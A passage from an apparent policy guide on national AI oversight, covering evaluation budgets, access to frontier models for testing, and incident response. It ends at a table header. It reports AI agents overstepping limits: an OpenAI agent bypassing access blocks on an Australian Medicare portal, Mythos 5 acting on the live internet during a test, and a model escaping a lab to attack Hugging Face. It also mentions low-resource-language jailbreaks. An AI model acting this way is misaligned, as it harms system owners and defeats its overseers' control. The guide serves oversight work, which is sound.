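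*Secondments* temporarily move specialists from one employer to another. In December 2025 the United States announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists who would spend two years in federal agencies, some on leave from technology companies. This arrangement can work for building software, but it is risky for oversight because an evaluator who plans to return to an AI developer has a reason to go easy on that company. Secondments from universities, hospitals or other regulators avoid most of this conflict.

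Fellowships for recent graduates cost less, but fellows need an experienced supervisor, so they add little to a unit with only one evaluator. Singapore requires holders of its public service scholarships to work for the state for several years, and a poorer country could attach the same condition when it pays for a degree abroad.

Training existing regulators is slower, but it relies on staff who already know how hospitals and banks work and are less likely to get job offers from AI companies. UNESCO and the Dutch digital infrastructure regulator began a training project for European authorities in 2023. Few measured results exist for secondments, fellowships or training. A government that tries one should at least record how many people finish, how many are still in public service two years later, and what reviews they have completed.

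### A budget based on Canada's

Canada's original C$50 million over five years comes to C$10 million a year. If half goes on staff and each post costs C$200,000 a year, including pension, taxes and office space, the institute can afford 25 posts.

The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If only a third of the budget goes to staff, close to the share in the first year of NIST's request, it pays for about 16 posts. If each post costs C$250,000, half the budget pays for 20. If the yearly budget stays flat while staff costs rise by 2 percent a year, the number of posts falls from 25 to 23 by the fifth year. If the C$50 million promised in 2026 also covers five years, the institute could pay for about twice as many posts while the two grants overlap.

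### A five-person unit in a lower-income country

The next budget is for an invented country where a senior official costs the state about $30,000 a year. All figures are assumptions, in US dollars. The evaluator costs more than the head of the unit. Many civil services forbid this, so the unit would need an exception to the pay scale. The last column gives the order of cuts if funding falls by 40 percent.

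| Item | Full budget | After the cut | Order and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | $45,000 | $45,000 | Keep |
| Technical evaluator | $50,000 | $50,000 | Keep |
| Policy lawyer | $30,000 | $30,000 | Keep |
| Incident and security liaison | $30,000 | $0 | 3: transfer the work to the emergency team |
| International liaison | $25,000 | $0 | 2: transfer the work to the foreign ministry |
| Computing and model access | $40,000 | $25,000 | 6: run fewer and smaller tests |
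| Outside experts | $30,000 | $10,000 | 4: keep one specialised test a year |
| Travel | $20,000 | $5,000 | 1: join most meetings online |
| Office, equipment and training | $30,000 | $15,000 | 5: delay replacements and courses |
| **Total** | **$300,000** | **$180,000** | |

The full budget is about 39 million Kenyan shillings, roughly an eighth of one percent of what Kenya's strategy would cost each year. Half the computing money rents a server with eight AI chips for 1,000 hours, assuming $20 an hour, and the other half pays for access to commercial models. This is enough to test systems the state uses and some open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters are public), but not to repeat the British institute's work.

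The $180,000 left after the cut would exactly cover the five salaries, leaving nothing for computing, experts or travel. The team would have no means of testing anything, although keeping everyone would look kinder in the budget debate. A government can preserve the reviews by keeping three people and some money for tests.

The two transfers work only if the emergency team and the foreign ministry accept the duties in writing, with named people and hours. Otherwise nobody will do the work. Dismissing permanent officials can be slow or expensive, so the unit should fill both liaison posts by secondment from the start, on terms that let the staff return to their old employers.

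A fall in the local currency can cause a smaller cut without any decision by parliament. Computing and travel cost $60,000 in the full budget, and foreign suppliers usually charge in dollars. If the currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the same purchases cost 25 percent more in local money. A reserve of about $15,000 would cover the difference for a year.

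## Getting access to models and testing them

With its budget for computing and models, the five-person unit can buy only what any customer can buy. Britain's institute can often test a model before customers see it, but in September 2026 it lost this early access for some of the most capable models. Most countries will have less access than Britain, so they need to know what they can learn from each level of access and which tests need no special access.

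### From published documents to internal records

A *system card* is a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Anyone can read one on the day of release and see which dangers the developer looked for. But outsiders cannot check the results, and the developer chooses which ones to publish. Reading the cards takes little time or money, so even a part-time official should do it. If a card reports no results in the national language, a local test could fill that gap.

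Testers can use a model through a website or a programming interface to see how it answers real questions in the local language, but they see the model and its safeguards together. Anthropic's public Fable 5.1, for example, is the restricted Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, as Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* explains. If Fable refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns that the safeguard worked on that prompt, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it. The developer may also change the model between tests, so testers should record the date and exact version.

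An *open-weight model* avoids both problems. The unit can download a fixed copy, remove its safeguards and test it as often as it likes without asking permission. It can also study the model's internal activity. But developers seldom publish the training data, so the unit may not be able to tell why the model behaves as it does. The results also may not apply to the closed models that ministries buy.

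An agreement to test models before release gives a government time to act. Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April 2026. Within about a week, the British institute had tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and ministers were using the results to warn companies in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The institute can also test models without their usual safeguards. Two OpenAI models tested this way, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a simulated company network, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The institute had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. A small country that built its own test of frontier hacking skills might find it already out of date when it was first used.

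Testing a model without its safeguards carries risks. In August 2026 the British institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic later said that the model's restrictions had been deliberately removed for the test and that it had been given internet access. A unit that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model should therefore keep the machine running it offline.

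Even a pre-release test covers only the model the developer hands over. To learn what happened during training or what incidents the company has had, an evaluator needs access to internal records. Anthropic has begun to grant this to METR, an American non-profit that measures AI capabilities and risks. According to Krone's *Anthropic gewährt externen Prüfern Zutritt*, six METR employees get company hardware, desks and access to internal systems, but they cannot see customer data, legally protected information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions in what METR publishes about risks and incidents, but has no veto, and METR can publicly challenge the redactions.

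Other evaluators get less access. According to appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse*, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the part of an Anthropic safety report that covers biological and chemical dangers. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access and needs the company's permission to publish.

### The dispute over British access

By August 2026, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk that Britain would lose access, before it happened, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. According to the same story, the American order cut off foreign users in June because the authorities had discovered a *jailbreak*, a way around the models' safeguards. The European Commission responded at the time that security was a shared problem and that the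 measures must not discriminate against partners.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for vetted American organisations only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that the British institute had never before missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic did not explain the decision, but said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for the restriction, though nobody has confirmed this. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

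On 7 September Liam Byrne (2026), chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request. Byrne wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI, business and the workforce, and did not ask about access to models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that de Zoete told Byrne in a letter that month that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1 at its release. Anthropic had therefore not singled Britain out.

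On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report the next day to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried.

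The Americans said they wanted to secure their own systems before partners received the models. An unnamed senior official added that the developers were American companies and that Washington had followed this policy with every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Britain's early test of Astra, unless the Americans had already finished their own review. The British government replied that the risks cross borders and no country can deal with them alone. Privately, officials also feared that falling behind in access would damage Britain's national security and economy.

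The American argument reasonably supports a short delay, because a government that learns a model can break into its networks should fix them quickly. It does not justify a long delay, because Britain also needs time to prepare. Attackers who have the model can reach British networks just as easily.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said the government had spent weeks negotiating with Washington and the developers to keep pre-release access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve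 us*.

The Indian Express pointed out that Narayan did not name all the models, and the White House had reportedly approached OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. His announcement therefore left it unclear whether Britain had obtained Mythos 5.1. The results the institute published for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December show that it still had access to OpenAI's models.

### What the EU and Germany obtained

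The EU has legal powers over developers that Britain lacks, but it got access to models later. The table compares the British institute with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Model | British institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Before release | By 10 September, three months after the first partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before release | About a week after launch |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not before release | Not by 10 September |

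In May 2026, OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic had not yet agreed to share Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a Commission spokesman as saying that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos if necessary.

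Around the end of May, Anthropic decided to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not have version 5.1.

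TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* presents ENISA's testing of the model as one of the first practical uses of the AI Act's new powers. That is doubtful, because Anthropic offered access two months before the powers took effect. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic may still have been more willing to negotiate because it knew the powers were coming.

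mobiFlip reported that Germany's BSI had still not tested Mythos by late October, but had investigated a July incident in which an OpenAI test model escaped a laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Canada, Japan and the other members of the International Network outside the United States were no better off than Britain when Mythos 5.1 came out.

A country with less to offer than Britain or the EU should plan its testing around a model's release date, but it can still prepare in case a developer offers access earlier. ENISA's negotiations suggest that a government should know in advance where it would run a restricted model, which staff could use it and who could see the results.

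### Ways to get more access

A *statutory evaluation right* lets a regulator demand access to a model without the developer's agreement. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, and if the information is insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

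This right may not cover models before release, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that when the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests, specialists doubted that the Act applied. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if the escape affected the EU market. The right also needs people who can use it, and the European Commission (2026) expects a new EU evaluation capacity to start work only in 2027. Australia plans its own evaluation duty.

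Procurement conditions suit a small country better, because the supplier wants the sale. The contract can require a test account with the same settings as the live system and notice before any change of model. It should also give testers written permission to try to break the safeguards, which the developer's ordinary terms may forbid. A local firm that resells a foreign model may be unable to promise all this, so the ministry should check before signing. These conditions cover only what the state buys, and testers still only have access to the model with its safeguards on.

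A country can get information about models it cannot test itself through an agreement with a better-placed institute. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to share with the International Network. They would ask whether the information might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or harm national security. If both answers are no, they would share it. If either is yes, they would withhold it from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They would decide uncertain cases one by one.

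| Default | Information |
|---|---|
| Share | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of AI incidents |
| Decide case by case | Early safety research; detailed test methods; capability forecasts; test results, once the model is out |
| Hold back | Models before release; test results before release; reports of cyber incidents at developers; model weights and other trade secrets |

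A small country can ask for everything in the first row but should put most of its effort into getting the test results in the second. Thurnherr warns that developers may resent an institute that shares detailed results, so a request for a two-page summary a week after release is more likely to succeed. The country can offer something in return, such as results in languages that the British institute cannot test.

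Thurnherr also expects the British and American advantage in information to be temporary, and Britain's shrank in September 2026. The British institute had not seen Mythos 5.1 when the model came out, so only an American body could have given Torvia results from its own tests.

Independent evaluators may keep their access when foreign governments lose it. METR is American, so a restriction on foreign organisations would not obviously affect it, and anyone can read what it publishes. But developers choose their evaluators, which is why experts quoted by Krone question the evaluators' independence. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A foreign government can set the evaluators' questions only if the developer agrees.

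Procurement conditions are the first step for a country like Torvia because it can impose them alone. The next is an agreement with the British institute, which requires little more than a diplomat's time. A statutory right of access makes sense mainly for a large market, or for several small countries that legislate together.

### Tests that need no special access

A government can test any public model in its own languages, and it may learn things the developer doesn't know. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. They got GPT-4 to comply with 79 percent of the requests in at least one language, while the English versions almost never worked. Newer models may refuse such requests much more reliably, but a government can check this for its own languages at little cost.

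An oversight body does not have to write every test itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has published its testing software, Inspect, and in November 2024 it released dozens of ready-made evaluations for anyone to use. A native speaker should check any translated tests, because a literal translation of a dangerous question may be harmless or meaningless.

Testers should usually start with the systems that the state already uses, before general-purpose chatbots. The ministry using a system has the records needed to check the results, and it can change or stop the system if the test goes badly. For example, a tester needs no help from a frontier developer to compare a welfare model's past predictions with what later happened to the families.

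Open-weight models let a unit study dangers that safeguards hide in commercial products. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old and is based on an index of general capability, so the gap in a particular field such as hacking could be larger or smaller. If the gap is still a matter of months, testing today's best open-weight model shows roughly what closed models could do earlier in the year. It also shows what criminals can already run without safeguards.

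### A small test in two languages

Suppose Torvia's welfare ministry has a chatbot, built on a foreign model, that answers questions about benefits in the majority language and one minority language. The evaluator first sends it 300 different prompts to check whether it reveals another claimant's personal data, and it never does.

This result does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

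*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The evaluator can therefore report, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives almost the same answer. (This is a one-sided bound. A two-sided 95 percent interval would extend to 1.2 percent.) A rate of 1 percent could still be unacceptable, because a chatbot that answers 10,000 questions a day would leak data 100 times a day. To lower the bound to 0.1 percent, the evaluator would need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

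Next they want to know whether wrong answers are more common in the minority language. If the true rates are 5 percent in the majority language and 10 percent in the minority one, the number of prompts needed in each language is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431.

The 1.96 sets a two-sided test at the 5 percent significance level, which gives a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference between the languages. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With only 100 prompts per language, the test would miss the difference almost three times out of four. If Torvia compared five minority languages with the majority one and divided the 5 percent among the five comparisons, it would need about 640 prompts per language.

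About 430 prompts in each of two languages produce 860 answers. If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, grading takes 86 hours, or about 11 working days. That fits within the 60 days Torvia allows for a review.

The calculations assume that the prompts are independent and resemble what claimants ask. Prompts that reword the same few questions are not independent. If the 300 prompts were 30 situations in 10 wordings each, and results within a situation had a correlation of 0.3, they would give only about as much information as 81 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 1 percent to about 3.7 percent. The calculations also assume that graders recognise every failure. If they miss one in five, the 1 percent bound should be closer to 1.25 percent. The formula for comparing languages treats the two sets of prompts as separate samples. If one set is a translation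 of the other, a paired test is more appropriate and may need fewer prompts.

Testing a chatbot with prompts that resemble ordinary questions cannot show that it is safe from an attacker, who will keep trying until something works. It also cannot show what the underlying model could do without its safeguards, or how it would behave as an agent working alone for hours. The results apply only to the version tested, so the evaluator should run the prompts again whenever the supplier changes the model. The evaluator should also keep the prompts secret so that the supplier cannot tune the chatbot to pass.

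## Preparing for incidents and responding to them

Testing covers only the systems that a government knows about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that nobody in Australia had bought or tested got into a government website, and the government heard about it twelve weeks later. Emails that a minister later tabled in parliament show why it took so long.

### Australia before the breach

In its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, the Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails it had proposed for high-risk AI. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the plan relied on existing privacy, consumer and workplace safety laws, and funded an AI Safety Institute that could advise but had no statutory powers. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed the plan because it avoided writing new laws for a technology that keeps changing. Rebecca Johnson,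 an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, objected that existing general laws do not address the autonomy of AI agents.

Services Australia, the agency that the agent broke into, runs the Medicare health insurance scheme. In 2024, national auditors had found the design of its procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. In May 2026 the Department of Home Affairs told all agencies to fix long-neglected security basics, because frontier AI was cutting the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from days to hours (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*).

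The government had started to change course on AI law before it knew of the breach. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, to become law early in 2027, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre. He did not yet want a single regulator. That month Andrew Charlton, a member of his government, said every relevant agency would pursue AI safety under existing laws, strengthened where necessary, according to independent MP Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), on her website.

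### How 84 days passed, and then nine more

OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the model bypassed access blocks on a Medicare statistics portal, read public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached medical records. Most accounts date the breach to 18 June, but Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts it in the early morning of 19 June, eastern Australian time, when it was still 18 June in California.

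OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox, and began to check the claim after the weekend. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of it nine days after the email.

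OpenAI had therefore apparently not noticed the breach for the first 55 of the 84 days before the email, but knew about it for the last 29. It also missed chances to mention the breach in person. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and discuss working together. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then.

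On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) opened a rapid review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* cover reporting thresholds and channels, the division of work between agencies, what AI companies must share, and whether existing offences are adequate. The government also ordered departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

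In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They have a commercial reason to want one, since a company that reports voluntarily gets bad headlines that its competitors can avoid by not reporting.

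### What Australia has decided

On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It also announced an AI safety regulator, which the review's published wording had left uncertain. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. But recommendation 3, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), only advises the government to "consider" mandatory reporting. The announcement therefore created no new legal duty for developers to report when their agents break into Australian systems.

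| Measure | Position after 10 November 2026 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| AI in national crisis plans | Agencies must report by the end of 2026 | Which plans will change |
| AI safety regulator with penalties | Announced; needs legislation | Size of the penalties, staff, start date |
| Rapid notice of incidents | Announced; needs legislation | Deadline and threshold |
| Independent evaluation of models | Announced; needs legislation | Terms of access |
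| "Failure to prevent" offence | Officials are studying it | Whether the government will propose it at all |

The government expects to announce details of its standards by the end of 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall* reports that the bill should reach parliament in early 2027. Developers would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards.

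The proposed offence would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would have less need to prove that someone intended the harm, which is hard when an agent acts without instructions. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery. It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any existing law. The federal police told parliament that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are too rich for fines to matter.

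The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the work. Its chief executive wants the government to set requirements for the people who test models and investigate serious incidents, according to Information Age. Such requirements would benefit the society's members, but the question is fair. Officials said that the AI Safety Institute would do the independent evaluations, but the review only asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs. If parliament passes the law before the institute has hired evaluators, developers will have to open their models to an institute that lacks the staff to examine them.

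### What developers must report, and how soon

Australia's drafters still have to define a reportable incident, and California's SB 53 shows how much the wording matters. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report it even in California. Any report would have gone to Californian officials, who might not have told the Australian government.

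The table covers the main duties on developers as they stood at the end of November 2026.

| Place | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
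| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | National authority | Tied to rules that start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In force |
| New York | 72 hours | State government | From January 2027 |
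| Australia | Not set | Not set | Bill planned for 2027 |
| Britain | None specific to AI | None | MPs have called for a duty |

Ordinary cybersecurity laws have shorter deadlines. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. But that duty falls on the organisation under attack, and Services Australia could not report the breach because it had not noticed it.

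A reporting deadline would have helped somewhat in the Medicare case. If OpenAI had had to give notice within 72 hours of 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. Under California's 15-day deadline, it would have heard 14 days earlier. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, so a reporting law also needs a duty to monitor agents that can reach the internet. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing old runs, so it evidently had usable records and could have searched them sooner.

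Developers will report more near misses if a report does not automatically become evidence against them. Recommendation 4 of the review suggests protections similar to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use what a company tells the cyber authorities about an incident. The protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes, or a developer could avoid a penalty for that conduct by reporting it first.

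Torvia can adopt a definition of an incident that does not require an injury. Under it, a developer must give notice when it has reason to believe that one of its AI systems has entered, changed or disrupted a computer system in Torvia without the owner's permission. It must also give notice when the AI system has caused, or nearly caused, a death, a serious injury or the loss of an essential service there. The first notice is due within 24 hours and need only state which system was affected, when the event happened, whether it is continuing and whom to call. A full report is due within ten days.

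Since Torvia would struggle to fine a foreign developer for being late, it can put the duty into its procurement contracts and ask other developers to accept it in writing. It can also ask the EU's AI Office to forward reports that concern Torvian systems.

### From the first message to the public account

Services Australia had cybersecurity analysts on duty around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. Torvia should therefore have one email address and one telephone number that reach the emergency team's duty officer at any hour. The official responsible for AI incidents should send both to the security teams of the main developers and ask each for a number that is also answered at any hour. Other public bodies need the duty officer's number too, because a developer may still write to the hospital or ministry whose system its agent entered.

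The duty officer then grades the report by what could happen next:

- *Severe*: the agent may still have access, lives are at risk, or an essential service has stopped. The team acts within an hour and calls the minister's duty officer.
- *Serious*: an agent got in or changed something, but its access appears to have ended. The team starts work the same day and tells the heads of the affected bodies.
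- *Minor*: an attempt failed, or a test exposed a weakness. The team replies within five working days and keeps a record.

The Medicare breach, as OpenAI's email described it, would have been at least serious. The agency's staff confirmed the flaw before reporting it to the national cyber centre, as they normally would with a tip about a website weakness. But the email described an intrusion that had already happened. Telling the centre on the Friday they found the email, and checking the claim over the weekend, would have saved four days, though this approach would occasionally raise a false alarm.

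Torvia's AI official works inside the emergency team, so technicians can start fixing the vulnerability while the official questions the developer. The team needs to know what task the agent had, which version of the model it used, which other systems it accessed, and whether other agents had the same task. The answers can lead the team to investigate more systems or agents. The OpenAI agent accessed three systems besides the Services Australia data, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny.

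Technicians often want to rebuild a damaged server immediately, but they should copy its logs and disks first because rebuilding can destroy evidence. Most of the remaining evidence belongs to the developer, so the official should ask it in writing to keep the agent's instructions, actions and any record of its reasoning. Someone also has to decide whether to report a crime to the police. In Australia, nobody had filed a formal report by November.

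The tabled emails show that Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Torvia can agree on a publication date with the developer, but it should set a limit, such as 72 hours after confirmation. It should extend that limit only while publication would help someone exploit an unfixed flaw. The first statement should separate what the team has checked from what it has not.

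The review after an incident needs someone who was not involved in the response. PM&C led Australia's review, but worked with Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies whose handling of the incident it had to examine. The government has kept the full report secret, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot check Marles's claim that the report found "really good cybersecurity protections". Torvia could ask its audit office to lead the review and publish everything except details of unfixed flaws.

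### What to settle in advance

A national risk register lists the emergencies a government should plan for, rates the likelihood and impact of each, and usually names a responsible department. Britain's 2023 register treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that builds up gradually. That classification makes sense for job losses or disinformation, but it gives an emergency team no specific event to rehearse. Torvia's entry should describe one: "An AI agent that nobody in Torvia controls enters the hospital booking system, and hospitals cannot make appointments for three days." The officials give it 3 out of 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact, name the head of the emergency team as its owner, and review the scores every year.

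Australia's review took a complementary approach, under which agencies responsible for existing crisis plans have to consider how AI could affect the hazard each plan covers. This suits a small state because a plan for power cuts, for example, already has a duty roster and a list of hospitals with generators.

The response plan for AI incidents can then be two pages long. Its most important line is the one that states who may take a public service offline without asking a minister. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* advises organisations to name an executive accountable for AI risks, and to accept brief outages of internet-facing services more often so that staff can fix flaws quickly. Torvia should list its essential services and decide how long each can be down and how staff will work during an outage.

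Britain plans to give incident response to its new National Agentic Security Unit while the AI Security Institute continues to test models. Torvia cannot afford a separate unit, but it can keep incident response apart from testing so that an emergency does not stop the reviews of welfare and hospital systems. The British unit has no results to judge yet, and it may learn of incidents late because developers have no legal duty to report them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the law.

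Governments also need a way to reach each other when a developer stops answering or its own government restricts what it can share. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, states agreed on a convention requiring a country to notify others at once of a nuclear accident that could affect them. AI has no equivalent treaty. For now, Torvia's foreign ministry can ask the American, British and EU authorities to each name a contact for AI incidents, and check twice a year that those contacts are still in the job.

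### A tabletop exercise

The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) advise organisations to test their response plans before a breach, according to Cyber Daily. The cheapest test is a tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible for responding talk through an invented emergency while a facilitator gives them new information.

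Torvia's exercise takes one afternoon. The participants are the AI official, an emergency team technician, a hospital manager, a press officer, and one person each from the foreign ministry and the data protection authority. They may use only the phone numbers, documents and legal powers they really have. Some of the failures in the last column happened in Australia, and the others are judgements about where one overworked official is most likely to get stuck.

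| Simulated time | New information | Right response | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 17:00 | A foreign developer emails the health service: its agent entered the booking system five weeks ago | Health service staff call the duty officer | The email waits until Monday |
| Hour 1 | The message could be a hoax | The official calls the developer on a number already on file and starts a log | Nobody has a number |
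| Hour 2 | The developer confirms the breach but cannot rule out continuing access | The official grades it severe and calls the minister's duty officer | Staff insist on confirming the flaw first |
| Hour 3 | The software supplier offers to rebuild the server | The technician copies logs and disks first | The rebuild destroys evidence |
| Hour 4 | The flaw is still open | The authorised manager takes bookings offline, and hospitals use paper | Nobody present can give the order |
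| Hour 6 | A journalist has the story | The press officer states what the team knows and when it will say more | The press officer promises that no data leaked |
| Hour 9 | The tax office finds similar traces | The official warns every public body | The official is on another call and misses it |
| Hour 12 | The official has been awake for 22 hours | A deputy takes over, using the log | There is no deputy |
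| Hour 24 | The developer stops sharing details at its government's request | The foreign ministry calls that government | The ministry knows only the embassy's general number |
| Hour 48 | The agent opened 400 patients' records | The data protection authority makes sure that the patients hear | Each office thinks the other will write to them |
| Hour 72 | Bookings work again | The official publishes an account, and the audit office sets a date for its review | Everyone returns to normal work |

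Having only one official causes several of these failures. Someone who works eight hours a day for 230 days a year is at work for 1,840 of the year's 8,760 hours. If notices arrive at random times, about four in five will come when the official is off duty. Torvia can solve this without hiring four more people. The emergency team's existing duty officers can handle the first two hours with a one-page checklist, and a trained deputy can take over when the official is tired or on leave.

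The failure at hour 4 takes longer to fix, because it may require a minister to sign a delegation or a hospital board to change its rules. The facilitator should therefore write down who will fix each failure and by when, and run the failed steps again a month later. Some weeks later, the emergency team can send a test notice to the health service's public mailbox in the middle of the night and time how long it takes to reach the duty officer.

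## Using parliaments, audit offices, courts and rights bodies

Torvia's audit office helps review incidents because it does not answer to the ministers whose work it examines. Parliaments, courts and human rights bodies are similarly independent, and many can start overseeing AI with powers they already hold. The table lists typical powers, which vary between countries. A *supreme audit institution* is the national office that checks how the government spends money and whether its programmes work.

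| Body | Power it usually has | First step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
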